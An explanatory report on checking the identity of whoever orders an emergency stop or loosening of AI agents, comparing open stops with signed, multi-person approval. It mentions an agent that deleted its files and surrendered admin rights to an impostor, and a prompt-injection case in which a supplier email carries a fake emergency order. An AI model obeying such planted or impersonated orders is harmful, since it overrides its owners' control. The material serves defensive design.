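# Verifying who invokes an emergency override of an automated AI system

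## What it means to verify who invoked an emergency override

An emergency override is a command, outside normal procedure, that stops, restricts, takes over or releases a running automated system. The invoker is the person or body that gives the command. Whoever receives it, whether a night operator or the software itself, has to determine whether the invoker is who they claim to be, usually while something is going wrong. Factories, hospitals and computer operations have faced this problem for decades. It now arises for AI because companies run AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks with little supervision and have direct access to tools such as payment accounts, file stores and browsers. Little published work specifically covers identity checks on AI overrides, so much of the evidence comes from the older settings.

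The running example is an invented firm with 200 AI agents that order supplies and pay invoices. Each agent may spend up to $1,000 a day without approval. One operator is on the night shift. At 03:10 a message declaring an emergency appears in the operations channel, a chat that both staff and agents read. It carries the name of the duty director, the manager on call that night. In version A, the sender orders every agent to stop. In version B, the sender orders the spending limit lifted.

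### Four questions in one message

The operator will probably first ask whether someone claiming to be the director really is the director. Checking that the invoker is who they claim to be is authentication. Authorization is the rule for what that person may order. Judgement is deciding whether the order is sound in the circumstances, and attribution is establishing afterwards who gave it. Under pressure, people tend to treat a good answer to one of these questions as an answer to all of them.

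Surapani, Dolabehera Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, separate authentication from authorization because the two fail in different ways. A valid credential shows where a request came from, but not whether its holder may make it. The same distinction applies to people. Suppose the director sent version B, but the firm's rules let only the head of finance change the spending limit. Then the order is unauthorized, even though its sender is genuine. Now suppose the rules let the duty director stop the agents at any hour, which covers version A, but the sender is a former contractor who has changed a display name. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, a legal study of how societies halt running systems, cites a real agent that shut itself down for a stranger who had used that trick.

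A real director with full authority can still give a wrong order, perhaps because a caller with a false story about a supplier has just frightened the director into action, or because the director has misread a chart. That order passes every identity check. A junior engineer might also see the agents paying a fraudster, doubt that anyone will listen to a junior engineer at three in the morning, and post version A under the director's name. That order is right, even though the identity is false and the engineer has no authority to give it. Perez's account of stopping also separates the question of who may stop a system from the question of what evidence justifies a stop.

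Proof of identity may even make judgement worse. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026), a study of how displayed identities sway AI agents that coordinate work, compares three remedies: hiding the identity cues, proving them genuine, and forcing a check before an agent changes anything in its workspace. Hiding the cues helped most consistently, improving results in 20 of 24 combinations of agent software and measure. Proving the cues genuine raised the final harm with every type of agent software, because the cues stayed visible and became more credible. The comparison used a single model and did not concern emergency orders, so it bears only indirectly on the 03:10 message. Still, it is a reason to doubt that a verified badge beside the director's name would make the agents more careful about what the director asks.

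Attribution can also fail when everything else is in order. If a genuine, entitled and correct director types the order from an account that six people share, nobody can show later who gave it. Attribution can also succeed when the other checks fail, since the contractor may fool everyone at 03:10 but leave traces that lead investigators to the right laptop by noon. Several recent proposals would make such traces routine. *AgenticOS* (2026), a design for an operating system for agents, calls for a record of each human confirmation, including the result, the person who confirmed, the scope of the approval and the version of the policy in force. *How to Count AIs* (2026) relies on cryptographic signatures, which let investigators trace an action through a chain of delegated keys to the human behind it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that an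 agent's credentials should be limited in scope and time, and that the agent should be unable to pass them on. These schemes mostly track what agents did and on whose behalf. They would help in the 03:10 case only if the director's order were entered in the same chain of records, and a chat message normally is not.

### Declared and verified identity

At 03:10, the operator has a declared identity, which is who the invoker claims to be, as given by a typed name, a display name, a voice or a job title. A verified identity is one tied to the invoker by evidence that an impostor would find hard to produce. That difficulty is a matter of degree, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) provides a detailed scale. The guidelines cover online services, including those that federal employees and contractors use.

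NIST recognises three kinds of evidence, which it calls factors: something the person knows, such as a password; something the person has, such as a device that contains a cryptographic key; and something the person is, such as a fingerprint. Two pieces of the same kind, such as a PIN and a password, count as a single factor.

NIST does not accept much of what would feel like proof of identity in the middle of the night. Answers to personal questions do not count because NIST does not regard them as secrets. A face or fingerprint counts only together with a physical device, since anyone can photograph a face and people leave fingerprints on what they touch. NIST rules out voice comparison altogether. That ban applies to automated systems, but an operator who phones the director and recognises the voice is relying on the same evidence, with no measured error rate. NIST lets services treat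 an unexpected location as a warning sign, but no such signal, including a familiar location, can replace an authentication factor.

Verification happens at two moments, and NIST's guidelines grade each on its own scale. The first is enrolment, when an organisation links an account to a real person. NIST's lowest option involves no such link. Level 1 requires checking the claimed details against credible sources, level 2 requires more evidence and stricter checks of it, and level 3 requires an on-site meeting with a trained agent who records at least one biometric characteristic. NIST lists accountability for high-risk actions among the reasons for enrolment checks, and gives the example of changing a dam's water release rate, which is similar to an emergency override. A firm normally completes these checks when it hires its director.

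The later moment is the login, where the 03:10 message is weak. The table lists the three authentication levels with an example of each.

| Level | What the person must prove | A possible form at 03:10 | Longest session before a fresh check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, basic confidence | Control of one authenticator | A password for the chat program | 30 days (recommended) |
| 2, high confidence | Two different factors | A password and a one-time code from a phone | 24 hours, or 1 hour without activity (both recommended) |
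| 3, very high confidence | Two different factors, one of them a cryptographic key that cannot leave its device | A hardware key that a PIN unlocks | 12 hours (required), or 15 minutes without activity (recommended) |

The last column matters because, at level 1, a message from the director's real account shows only that someone logged in as the director at some point in the past month. A thief who picked up the open laptop could have sent it. Level 2 shortens that period, but an impostor can still set up a false login page, collect the code that the director types there and pass it on to the real service. NIST therefore does not count typed codes as resistant to phishing, and level 3 requires a method that is. A service can also start at a low level and require a higher one when the stakes rise. In version B, the chat message might only open the request, which the director would then have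 to confirm with the hardware key.

Under NIST's approach, an organisation initially chooses a level by the harm an intruder could do: level 1 for low harm, level 2 for moderate and level 3 for high. It then has to consider the harm the identity system itself may cause, including locking out the right person. Disputes about override checks concern these two errors: false acceptance, which treats an impostor as an entitled invoker, and false refusal, which turns away or delays a genuine one.

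NIST requires that a biometric system, such as a fingerprint or face scanner, match the wrong person no more than once in 10,000 comparisons, and recommends that it fail to match the right person less than 5 per cent of the time. The tolerance for false refusal is up to 500 times the tolerance for false acceptance. The reasoning is that a genuine user can usually try again or use another method. That is sensible for a tax account, but in version A each new attempt gives 200 agents more time to do whatever prompted the order, so the ratio cannot simply carry over.

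The guidelines do not explicitly address authentication between machines, so they help little once one agent relays the director's order to the other 199. They also do not protect against people willingly sharing credentials, which NIST concedes few technical controls can detect. If the director has lent a deputy the hardware key and the PIN, the deputy passes a level 3 check and is logged as the director.

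### Orders that restrict and orders that loosen

Version A is a restricting override, which makes the system do less by pausing it, stopping it or withdrawing access. Version B is a loosening override, which lets the system do more by lifting a limit, skipping an approval or restarting it after a stop. The sender, the channel and the evidence are the same in both versions, but the consequences of a mistake differ.

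If the operator obeys an impostor in version A, the firm loses a night's purchasing and restarts in the morning. If the operator turns away a genuine director, the agents carry on, but they still can't spend more than $200,000 a day. In version B, an operator who obeys an impostor removes that limit, and the firm may never recover the money. Turning away a genuine director delays some purchases until somebody can confirm the order. On these assumptions, it makes sense to ask for less evidence before a stop than before a release. NIST's guidelines allow this, because they let organisations divide a service and apply a lower level of assurance to its less sensitive functions.

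The asymmetry depends on what the agents do, however. Perez points out that abruptly halting a process plant can cause the release of material that the halt was meant to prevent, so trained operators have to shut the plant down in sequence. An impostor who can stop a business every night also has an easy way to sabotage it. And some orders to stop agents loosen control over the rest of the system. Suppose 20 of the firm's 200 agents screen the payments of the other 180 for fraud. An order to stop only those 20 leaves the other 180 less restricted than before. Orders should be judged by their effect on the whole system, and a program that sorts commands by the word "stop" will sometimes get this wrong.

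### Where a check can sit

A model's output takes effect only when another program acts on it. As Perez explains, a model asked to send an email only emits a request, and the program with access to the email account sends the email. A check on who invoked the override can therefore sit inside the model or at several points outside it.

The model is the most obvious place to verify who sent an override, and the least secure. It receives both the 03:10 message and the director's name as text, and it can learn the result of a hardware key check only if other software passes it on. Developers can train or instruct the model to be suspicious, but Perez concludes that instructions and training cannot reliably enforce the authority to stop, and that a stop needs controls the agent cannot alter, disable or bypass.

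The software around the model can supply such controls. The firm could program it to accept emergency commands only through a separate console with a level 3 login, so that a chat message could not trigger an override. Surapani and colleagues propose that the software check authority every time an agent tries to use a tool. In version B, the payment program would then reject any spending above the old limit even if all 200 agents believed the message.

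Operators can also stop an agent more broadly through the account system, because an agent without valid credentials can no longer reach the services it uses. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) sets out a design in which revoking one credential also invalidates every credential derived from it, including those of sub-agents. Verifying who invoked the override then means verifying who logged in to the account console. Many firms would struggle to use this method precisely. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, cite figures according to which 45.6 per cent of organisations run agents on shared keys, and only 21.9 per cent treat agents as separate identities. Revoking a shared key stops everything that depends on it, and the key's log cannot show which agent did what.

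Staff, unlike an account console, can ask what the emergency is. The night operator can call the director on a number from the staff directory, wake a second manager, or look at what the agents are doing. Staff are therefore well placed to test whether an order is sound as well as who gave it. But relying on staff is also the slowest way to check, and people tire and defer to rank.

Technicians in the data centre can cut power or network connections, and the check on who invoked the override may be a door badge or a telephone call from the customer. Hardware can also act without anyone invoking it. *Law at the Speed of AI* describes one such design, Sentry, from the chipmaker NVIDIA. NVIDIA says Sentry watches agents from outside the computer they run on and can quarantine an agent within milliseconds if it tries to leave its boundary.

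A firm that checks carefully in one of these places gains little if another accepts orders from anyone. For example, a strict login on the account console does not protect the 200 agents if they also accept orders through the chat channel. A stop can also take effect in one place while the activity continues in another.

Most views on how much to check the identity of someone ordering an emergency override fall into four groups. The most permissive is that anyone may stop the agents, under any name, because a needless stop usually does less harm than a late one. A much stricter view is that only people with a verified identity may command the system, since an impostor would invent an emergency. A third is that the invoker should be able to act at once, with alerts, logs and a review the next day to expose abuse. The fourth is that public authorities should give the order, an idea that reached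 the US Congress in July 2026 in a bill called the AI Kill Switch Act. The firm would then have to work out whether the official contacting it is genuine.

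## The case for letting anyone stop the system

Machine-safety engineers generally hold that anyone who sees a danger should be able to stop the machine, because the danger itself justifies the stop. When a machine catches someone's sleeve, the nearest person may be a trainee, a cleaner or a visitor. Requiring a login would delay that person and shut out anyone without an account.

Railways worked on this principle more than a century ago. Perez describes the Metropolitan Railway's 1898 rule book, under which engine-drivers, guards, gatekeepers and fog-signalmen carried detonators, small charges they could clip to the rail to warn an oncoming train. A driver who ran over one could not tell from the bang who had placed it, but had to stop anyway.

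### What the emergency-stop standards require

The main international standard on emergency stops is the International Organization for Standardization's ISO 13850, *Safety of machinery* (2015). It defines an emergency stop as a function that averts or reduces a hazard and is triggered by "a single human action." A machine that required a login before stopping would not meet this definition, because the login would be a second action. The standard also requires the function to be available at all times and to override every other operation, without impairing protective functions such as fire suppression or the release of trapped people.

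The standard requires buttons to be within reach of the operator "and others who could need to actuate them", according to *ISO13850*, a guide from the switch manufacturer IDEC that quotes many of the clauses. Another clause advises against putting words on the button or its background. Red on yellow is enough, and IDEC explains that a worker may pause over a label in a language they cannot read. Requiring a password would also delay the worker, since typing one takes longer than reading a word.

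ISO also requires designers to build the stop so that nobody has to weigh its effects before pressing the button. Much of the case for letting anyone press it depends on this requirement. A passer-by cannot judge what halting a conveyor will do further down the line, so the designers must work that out beforehand and make the result safe. The standard excludes machines on which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk.

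A related standard on the electrical equipment of machines, IEC 60204-1, sorts stops into three categories. Category 0 cuts the power at once. Category 1 brings the machine to a controlled halt and then cuts the power. Category 2 brings it to a controlled halt but leaves the power on. *Stop Category*, by the sensor maker wenglor, explains that engineers may use categories 0 and 1 in an emergency, but category 2 only for changing the operating mode. ISO leaves the choice of category to a risk assessment and allows for a predetermined shutdown sequence, so an untrained person can start an ordered shutdown with one press.

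Restarting is more tightly controlled than stopping. Under the ISO standard, the stop stays in force until someone deliberately releases it, and no start command works in the meantime. Releasing the button must not start the machine, and the instructions must tell users to inspect the machine first and find out why someone pressed the button. Under the EU's Machinery Regulation, too, releasing the device may "only permit restarting". This caution makes sense because people usually have time to think once a machine is safely stopped, and a hasty restart can injure someone still inside it. IDEC recommends switches that several workers can padlock, each keeping their own key, so that nobody can release the stop while a colleague is in the danger zone.

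US rules for offshore oil and gas facilities, published in the Electronic Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), go further and reserve the restart for one person. Companies must give all personnel the responsibility and authority to stop work that creates an imminent danger, without fear of reprisal. Anyone told to stop must comply immediately. Work may resume only when the person with "ultimate work authority" on the facility determines that the danger is over, and someone must record that decision in writing. Everyone on board must know who that person is at all times, including when the role changes hands. A person's identity therefore matters only for the restart. The rules cover people working together on a platform, where others can tell who raised a false alarm, but they are a close legal model for an override that anyone can invoke and only a designated person can lift.

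### The stop button at Davis station

A stop button that anyone may press does not guarantee that someone will press it. Shortly before five in the morning on February 27, 2026, Steven McCluskey fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station in Somerville, near Boston. His shirt caught in the steps and tightened around his throat. Anyone was allowed to press the marked stop button beside the escalator, but Perez reports that surveillance video shows riders passing for more than twenty minutes without doing so. Elevator World's *Fatal MBTA Escalator Accident Back in the News Amid Probe* (2026) reports that about 12 people walked past and that the first emergency call came roughly 18 minutes after the fall. A transit employee stopped the escalator at 5:21, and McCluskey died ten days later.

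Anyone at Davis could have pressed the button without a password, rank or expertise. Indifference does not fully explain why riders didn't, since two of them briefly pulled at McCluskey before moving on. Perez also cites a study of security footage from several countries, which found that at least one bystander stepped in during nine out of ten public conflicts. Apparently, some of the riders were willing to help but either did not think of the button or did not feel it was theirs to press, and access rules cannot fix either problem.

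Trained people with full authority to stop may still fail to do so. Perez cites a Flight Safety Foundation project on airline landings, in which pilots broke off only about 3 per cent of unstable approaches, although the rules required them to do so every time. Permission alone therefore does not ensure that someone will stop a system, and advocates of letting anyone do so can overrate how much permission helps.

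After the Davis death, the Massachusetts Bay Transportation Authority (MBTA), which runs the station, said that "anyone can stop an escalator in an emergency", as The Nightly's *Escalator accident* reported, and began a publicity campaign. The City of Cambridge's *Escalator Safety* (2026) advises riders to note where the stop buttons are as they approach. In July the same escalator caught another rider's clothing. This time the person ahead pressed the button, according to WHDH's *New video shows escalator injury at Davis Square T station* (2026), and the rider suffered a hand injury. Perez puts the delay at about two minutes. The campaign may have helped, but two accidents are too few to separate its effect from luck in who was standing nearby.

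Publicizing a stop control can invite misuse. Washington's transit authority once left its escalator stop buttons unadvertised because it feared that pranksters would press them and make riders fall. It ordered prominent signs only in 1989, after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled the rider.

### An open stop for AI agents

Perez imagines an AI agent that lets a connected oven overheat while the only person present is a child without an account. The child can see the fire but has none of the permissions needed to stop the agent. The firm with 200 purchasing agents could face a milder version, because a warehouse clerk might notice absurd deliveries piling up hours before anyone with administrator rights looks at a dashboard.

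Little advice has been written specifically for AI systems. The Institute for Autonomous Companies' *Designing Human Override Systems* warns against overrides that make the operator go through three dashboards, two logins and a confirmation box while the damage continues. It recommends a stop that takes one action, works within seconds and runs on a channel that the agents' own traffic cannot block. It also recommends monthly drills, because login tokens expire and links break without anyone noticing. *Who Can Trigger Break-Glass (Level 2 or Above)* covers high-risk AI systems and would let anyone at or above the second level of the oversight hierarchy halt the system without senior management's approval. The company would train these people and protect them from reprisal. Both guides are short and based on experience and common sense rather than measurements. They indicate what an open stop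 for agents might look like, but the machinery and offshore rules carry more authority.

Neither guide lets everyone stop the system. The second relies on a list of authorised people. The first calls for a "pre-authenticated" channel, which checks the operator's identity at login, before an emergency. At the firm, the night operator could log in at the start of the shift, and a stop control would stay live on the console until morning. But anyone who sits down at the console could then use the control, which is tolerable only if it can do little harm.

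For AI agents, "anyone" is best read as anyone on the staff, through a channel that outsiders cannot reach. A wall button limits misuse because the person pressing it has to be standing there. A prankster at a station can press only one button at a time, possibly in view of a camera. If the stop control were on a public web page, anyone in the world could use it, and a simple script could press it all night. With a staff-only channel, a clerk could still stop the system without special rights or proof of being the director.

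Staff also need to see that the stop has worked. In 2013 an electrical fault filled a London Underground carriage with smoke at Holland Park station. Passengers pulled the alarm, saw no response and could not open the doors, so about 13 of them, including children, climbed out onto the track. Perez reports that the alarm worked as designed. A clerk who presses stop and still sees payments arriving may start unplugging machines or deleting accounts. The firm could prevent some of this by showing immediately which agents have stopped and which payments are still going through.

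### When stopping does harm

The main objection to letting anyone stop the system is that the person who does so may not know what else depends on it. Process plants have to be shut down in sequence because they keep materials under pressure, at high temperature or in the middle of a reaction. After a fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery in 2012, California gave refinery employees a narrower right than offshore workers have: any employee can recommend a shutdown, but only the qualified operator in charge of the unit can order one.

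Even a stopped system may depend on something that is still running. In July 2013 an engineer parked a train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope above the Quebec town of Lac-Mégantic and set too few hand brakes to hold it. The train also relied on air brakes, which a running locomotive kept pressurized. When that locomotive caught fire, firefighters shut off its fuel and switched off its electrical breakers, as railway instructions directed. The air pressure slowly leaked away, the train rolled into the town, and 47 people died. Checking the firefighters' identities would not have helped, because they had good reason to act and followed the instructions.

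AI agents can also fail badly when they halt at the wrong moment. Perez notes that a halted agent leaves behind scheduled tasks and instructions it has already sent, and that a clean stop has to deal with each of them. If the operator revokes the credentials of one of the firm's agents after it has paid an invoice but before it has recorded the payment, the agent may pay the invoice again after the restart. Another agent might be stopped after cancelling an order with one supplier but before placing the replacement.

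People also misuse emergency stops deliberately. The British train company Greater Anglia recorded 219 malicious uses of passenger alarms in 2018, which caused more than 4,100 minutes of delay, or about 19 minutes each. British railway byelaws set fines for pulling an alarm without reasonable cause, but a fine works only if someone can identify the culprit. Perez notes that when everyone present may press a button, it can be impossible to find out afterwards who did. An emergency stop can also hurt people. Washington's escalators had a gentle stop for ordinary use that took up to 60 inches, while an emergency stop is immediate and can throw riders off their feet.

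### An open pause with a reserved restart

Defenders of the open stop can meet most of these objections by limiting what it does. Everyone on the staff could pause the agents into a safe state, while deletion, full shutdown and restart would require a verified identity and specific authority. Passenger alarms on modern British trains work similarly. Pulling the alarm at a platform applies the brakes. Between stations, the train keeps moving and the driver decides whether to stop or continue to the next platform, where people can get off safely. This lets anyone raise the alarm without giving passengers the power to strand the train in a tunnel.

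For the purchasing agents, a safe pause would resemble a category 1 stop. The agents would stop taking new work, finish or cancel any payment in progress, and record their progress. The payment program would then cut off their access. Leaving their credentials active during the pause would be closer to a category 2 stop, which machine-safety engineers do not accept in an emergency because the machine still has power. An agent that could still spend money might resume by mistake or on someone else's instruction.

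The firm also has to choose which agents the pause covers. ISO normally calls for one stop to cover the whole machine, but allows separate zones when stopping everything would create new hazards. It also does not let a stop impair other protective functions. The 20 agents that screen payments for fraud serve a protective function, as the fire suppression system does, so the open pause should halt the other 180 and leave the screening agents running until the last payment has cleared.

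The agent that obeyed a stranger with a changed display name shows how much these limits matter. According to Perez, the agent shut down, deleted its files, and handed over its administrative privileges. If the stranger could only have triggered a pause, the owner would have lost some working time but kept the files and privileges.

Even with a limited open control, a malicious employee could pause the agents every night, and the firm would have to find that person or tighten access. Some systems have no safe state that a single action can reach. For those, California's refinery rule is the better model. It lets anyone call for a stop, but a qualified operator orders it. An open control is appropriate when the designers have made the pause safe enough that the person using it does not need to understand the consequences.

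In version A, where the 03:10 message orders every agent to stop, this approach lets the night operator pause the agents without first settling the hardest question, whether the sender is really the director. The operator can investigate afterwards. A junior engineer who sees the agents paying a fraudster doesn't need to impersonate the director, because any employee's request is enough for a pause. If the message had ordered the operator to delete the agents or close their accounts, the operator would pause them and wait for proof of identity before doing anything more.

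The argument for letting anyone stop the system does not support Version B, which lifts the spending limit and so is closer to a restart. The Machinery Regulation's basic rule on starting is that a person must deliberately operate the proper control. The same rule applies to any "significant change in the operating conditions," with exceptions where no hazard results. Raising the spending limit would be such a change.

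An impostor could also try to combine the two versions by using the open pause at 03:10 and then, at 03:25, posting an all-clear in the director's name with a higher limit so that the agents can catch up. The operator should treat the second message as a new request from an unverified sender. The firm therefore has to decide in advance who may approve a restart at that hour and make sure the night operator knows how to reach them.

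## The case for obeying only people whose identity has been verified

A security engineer who saw the false all-clear at 03:25, which raises the spending limit, would ask why the firm lets a chat message change that limit at all. An override skips the normal approvals, so whoever controls the override channel has more power than any ordinary user. An attacker could try to slip forged invoices past 200 agents one at a time, but would do much better to forge a single order that all 200 obey.

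An impostor also has good reason to invent an emergency. A crisis explains the odd hour, the unfamiliar channel and the missing paperwork, and it makes the operator reluctant to spend ten minutes making calls to check the request. If the firm relaxes its checks whenever someone declares an emergency, an attacker can weaken them by declaring one. The engineer therefore wants the check on an override to be at least as strict as the check on the ordinary command it replaces, however urgent the message sounds.

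An impostor may not need the director's name to misuse an AI agent. Surapani and colleagues apply an old idea from computer security, the confused deputy, which is a program that holds authority and uses it for someone who has none. A purchasing agent reads suppliers' emails as well as staff messages. If a supplier hides the wording of an emergency order in an email, the agent may treat it as an instruction and spend the firm's money on the supplier's behalf.

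This reasoning is strongest for overrides that loosen the system's restrictions and for stops that nobody can undo, such as deleting the agents. It is weaker for a safe pause.

### From enrolment to receipt

Suppose the real director has a good reason for a narrower form of version B. A supplier's warehouse has flooded, and 20 of the agents need to buy elsewhere before morning. The director wants to raise their daily limit from $1,000 to $3,000 until 06:00.

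Long before the emergency, the firm must enrol the director by checking their identity in person and then issuing them a small hardware device that generates two linked numbers, a private key and a public key. The private key stays inside the device and produces signatures. The public key goes into the firm's register of people who may give overrides, and any program can use it to check that a signature came from the matching private key. The in-person check stops a stranger from registering as the director. Because signing requires the device, a thief cannot use a copied password to sign from another machine.

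The register then becomes a target, because anyone who can edit it can add their own key. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (Fernandez, 2026) describes a protocol in which a halted AI agent can resume only after a named person signs a decision. The agent's software can read the register but not change it, and any change requires a separate signed decision. In a test where the register held the wrong public key for a genuine signer, the software rejected all 1,000 of that person's signatures. This is the right response to a tampered register, but it also locks out a genuine signer, so a firm should test its keys before an emergency.

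At 03:12 the director opens the override console and enters the order. The console replies with a challenge, a fresh random number that the firm's software will accept only once. This prevents replay, in which an attacker records a genuine order and sends it again later. A time limit alone is not enough. In Fernandez's tests, software that checked only that an approval was less than five minutes old accepted the same approval 1,000 times in a row. When the software also kept a list of used numbers, it accepted the first copy and rejected the other 999. The list must survive a restart, or an attacker who can crash the software can use the number again.

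The director's device then signs the challenge together with the whole order: the action (raise the limit), the target (these 20 agents), the scope (to $3,000 a day) and the expiry time (06:00). If someone on the network changes 20 agents to 200 and $3,000 to $30,000, the signature no longer matches and the order fails. Both ends must write the order in exactly the same form, because the signature depends on the exact characters. If one program writes the amount as 3000 and another as 3000.0, a genuine order will fail. Fernandez uses a published standard that specifies such details.

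Fernandez tried nine kinds of attack on 200 signed approvals, and the software caught all 1,800 attempts. The attacks included altered evidence, random signatures, signatures from an unregistered key and a swapped name. These results mainly confirm that the code works, since a sound signature scheme rejects altered messages by design. The tests did not alter the scope of an approval, but the signature covers the scope, so the software should catch that change too. However, the scope field is free text, so a program can confirm that the director signed the words "20 agents until 06:00" without being able to enforce them.

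Software outside the model has to check the signature, since the model sees only text. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (He and Yu, 2026) describes such a program, called a broker. The agents hold no credentials for changing anything important. They submit each proposed change to the broker with a signed certificate from a separate approval system, and the broker compares the request with the certificate field by field. It refuses any order containing a limit that no part of the system can enforce, which deals with the free-text problem. At the firm, the broker would also look up whether the duty director is allowed to change spending limits.

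The broker also checks whether circumstances have changed since approval. This protects against orders that were sensible when signed but have since become dangerous, though it also causes false refusals. At the strictest setting, where any change blocks the request, He and Yu's broker refused 4.2 per cent of requests in a simulated workload. The simulated changes included edits to descriptions and labels. Conditions change quickly in an emergency, so a firm would want the broker to check only for changes that matter to the order.

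If every check passes, the broker carries out the order with a temporary credential limited to that task, so a thief who steals the credential can do little with it. In He and Yu's prototype, these credentials last 60 seconds on one platform and 15 minutes, the provider's minimum, on another.

The last step is a signed receipt, in which the broker records either the outcome of the attempt or a refusal and the check that failed. If the firm sends each receipt to the person named in the order, a director who never gave the order finds out within minutes. Fernandez links the records so that each depends on the one before it, and the software detected all 500 attempts to change, delete, reorder or forge entries. But an insider with the secret key that protects the chain could rebuild all of it, so the operators whose actions appear in the log should not hold that key.

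Computers do all of this quickly: the broker built by He and Yu added a median of 28 milliseconds to a change on one platform and 137 milliseconds on the other. Nearly all the delay in a verified command comes from people, who have to wake up, find the device and remember the PIN.

### How two recent designs handle human orders

He and Yu tested the broker against 1,000 cases each of replayed, altered, outdated and uncertified requests, among others, and it blocked every one. In all these tests, the broker was checking machine-issued certificates. The emergency path for humans is only a proposal. Certified operators would sign an override request under a separate policy. The broker would check the signature against administrative keys and act only if the emergency policy allowed the change. Every override would raise an alert and go into a permanent record.

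He and Yu keep this path apart from the agents' ordinary one so that a compromised agent cannot reach it. They also list local administrators among those the system should not simply trust, because one might attempt a malicious override. Both choices are sensible, but the signed request still goes through the broker, even though the path is meant for failures such as network outages. He and Yu acknowledge that a broker outage blocks every change the agents try to make. It would also block the human order, unless the firm had another way in, such as the emergency accounts many firms keep for when their login service is down.

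The broker offers a quick way to stop agents. Each certificate carries the current value of a global counter, and raising the counter cancels every certificate not yet used. In the tests, the broker was rejecting all the old certificates within 5.2 seconds, but temporary credentials already in use could last up to 15 minutes on the slower platform. A firm that used the counter as a stop button would need to tell its operators about that delay.

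Ruan and Zhang (2026), in *AgentCity*, consider agents that belong to many owners and trade with one another on a public blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party controls. Human adjudicators sit on an "Override Panel" that can freeze and unfreeze operations, amend the basic rules and order sanctions. An adjudicator acts through a registered blockchain address, which only the holder of its private key can use. To change certain financial settings, an adjudicator must also sign a structured statement of the change and attach a written justification.

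AgentCity makes stopping an agent much easier than restarting it. Software freezes an agent if its output departs too far from its usual pattern, or if it makes more than 40 tool calls or sends more than 120 messages on one task. Repeated freezes within 20 minutes stop the whole job. Only the panel can lift a freeze. The strict view of identity therefore applies to releasing an agent, but no human has to be identified to restrict one.

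Ruan and Zhang worry about corrupt adjudicators as well as impostors. They require at least five adjudicators to take part in a decision and recommend seven. They also bar anyone with a stake in the case and limit how often one person may be the sole approver of the same type of decision. That last rule is hard to reconcile with a quorum of five. Their outline code for unfreezing an agent also checks only that the request comes from an authorised panel address. Anyone building the system would have to ensure that this address can act only with the quorum's approval, or a single key could be enough to unfreeze the agent.

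Ruan and Zhang described AgentCity before they had main results. They had run small pilots with five agents and mock contracts, and the larger experiments were still in progress. Those experiments replace the human adjudicators with a fixed decision program, leave out corrupt owners and outside attackers, and measure the panel's response time in simulation rounds. Even if they succeeded completely, they would not show whether five real people can agree on an order in the middle of the night.

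Fernandez's results have the same gap. The tests covered 1,800 halts that needed a signed human decision, but a program made those decisions by comparing a number with a threshold. With the default settings, it approved a restart every time. These projects provide decent evidence that software can reject a forged order, but almost no evidence about how people would cope with giving a genuine one.

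### Requiring more than one approval

If a single key controls the override, an attacker who steals it gains the whole override channel, and the override may be unavailable when the key holder can't be reached. The usual remedy is k-of-n approval, in which a command takes effect only when at least k of n named people approve it. Each approver signs the same command with their own key, and the software counts each person once.

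Suppose the firm gives keys to five people. Each person can be reached within ten minutes with probability 0.6, and a thief has each key with probability 0.02, all independently. The chance of reaching at least one of the five is 1 − 0.4⁵, or 99 per cent. The chance of reaching at least two is lower by the chance of reaching exactly one, which makes it 1 − 0.4⁵ − 5 × 0.6 × 0.4⁴, or 91 per cent. Replacing 0.6 with 0.02 and 0.4 with 0.98 in these formulas gives the chance that a thief has enough keys to forge an order. The last column of the table changes one assumption, explained below the table.

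| Approvals required | Obtainable within ten minutes | Forgeable, independent thefts | Forgeable, with a shared weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 99% | 9.6% | 5.9% |
| 2 of 5 | 91% | 0.4% | 1.1% |
| 3 of 5 | 68% | under 0.01% | 1.0% |

A firm that relied on the director alone would reach its key-holder 60 per cent of the time and face a 2 per cent risk of forgery. Requiring approval from any two of five key-holders is better on both counts, because more people are available to approve and a forger has to fake two signatures. Letting any one of the five approve gives the best availability, but it nearly quintuples the risk of forgery because a thief could use any of the five keys. Requiring all five would reduce availability to 8 per cent.

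These figures depend heavily on the key-holders being independent, which they rarely are in practice. They may have bought the same model of device, keep their keys in the same office safe, or approve orders through the same web page. The last column assumes a 1 per cent chance that one such weakness exposes all five keys at once, while keeping each key's overall probability of theft at 0.02. An attacker can then forge two approvals 1.1 per cent of the time and three 1.0 per cent, so requiring a third signature lowers availability by 23 percentage points and adds almost no security. The firm would gain more by buying a second model of device.

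All five people may also be unreachable at once because they are at the same conference, asleep in the same time zone or dependent on the same phone network. If there is a 10 per cent chance that nobody can be reached, and each person is still reachable 60 per cent of the time overall, the chance of getting one approval falls from 99 to 90 per cent and the chance of getting two falls from 91 to 86 per cent. The emergency itself may cause the outage, or an attacker can try to cause one to prevent an override. A higher threshold makes the attack easier, because the attacker must keep four people away to block a two-of-five rule but only three to block a three-of-five rule.

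Fernandez tested the counting rules with three simulated signers. In 1,000 attempts at each variation, the software rejected every order that had too few signatures, a forged second signature or the same person's signature twice. But the definition of a valid group approval omits the five-minute age limit that applies to single approvals. Collecting signatures takes time, so a longer limit makes sense, but with no limit someone could collect two signatures in March and use them in June. An expiry time in the signed order would prevent that.

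Requiring several keys also doesn't guarantee that several people approve an action. The survey *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) gives an example in which two of three signers must approve what an agent does with money. The signers are a hardware wallet, a share of a key split between computers, and a "human backup". Only the last is plainly a person, so depending on who controls the other two, the agent could meet the threshold without anyone's approval. Emergency overrides should therefore require approval from a minimum number of named people.

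### Two-person control of nuclear weapons

The US military has worked on this problem since the early 1960s. In June 1962 President Kennedy signed National Security Action Memorandum 160, which ordered coded locks, known as permissive action links, for nuclear weapons assigned to NATO commands. Soldiers holding a weapon could not use it until someone with the authority to release it sent the code.

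The two-person rule protects against an authorised insider. The US Department of Defense's *Dictionary of Military and Associated Terms* (2001) defines it as requiring at least two authorised people to be present, each able to detect an incorrect or unauthorised procedure. This is stricter than requiring two signatures, because a colleague who approves whatever appears on a phone would satisfy a two-of-five rule but not the military one. In Minuteman missile launch centres, designers placed the two key switches too far apart for one officer to turn both.

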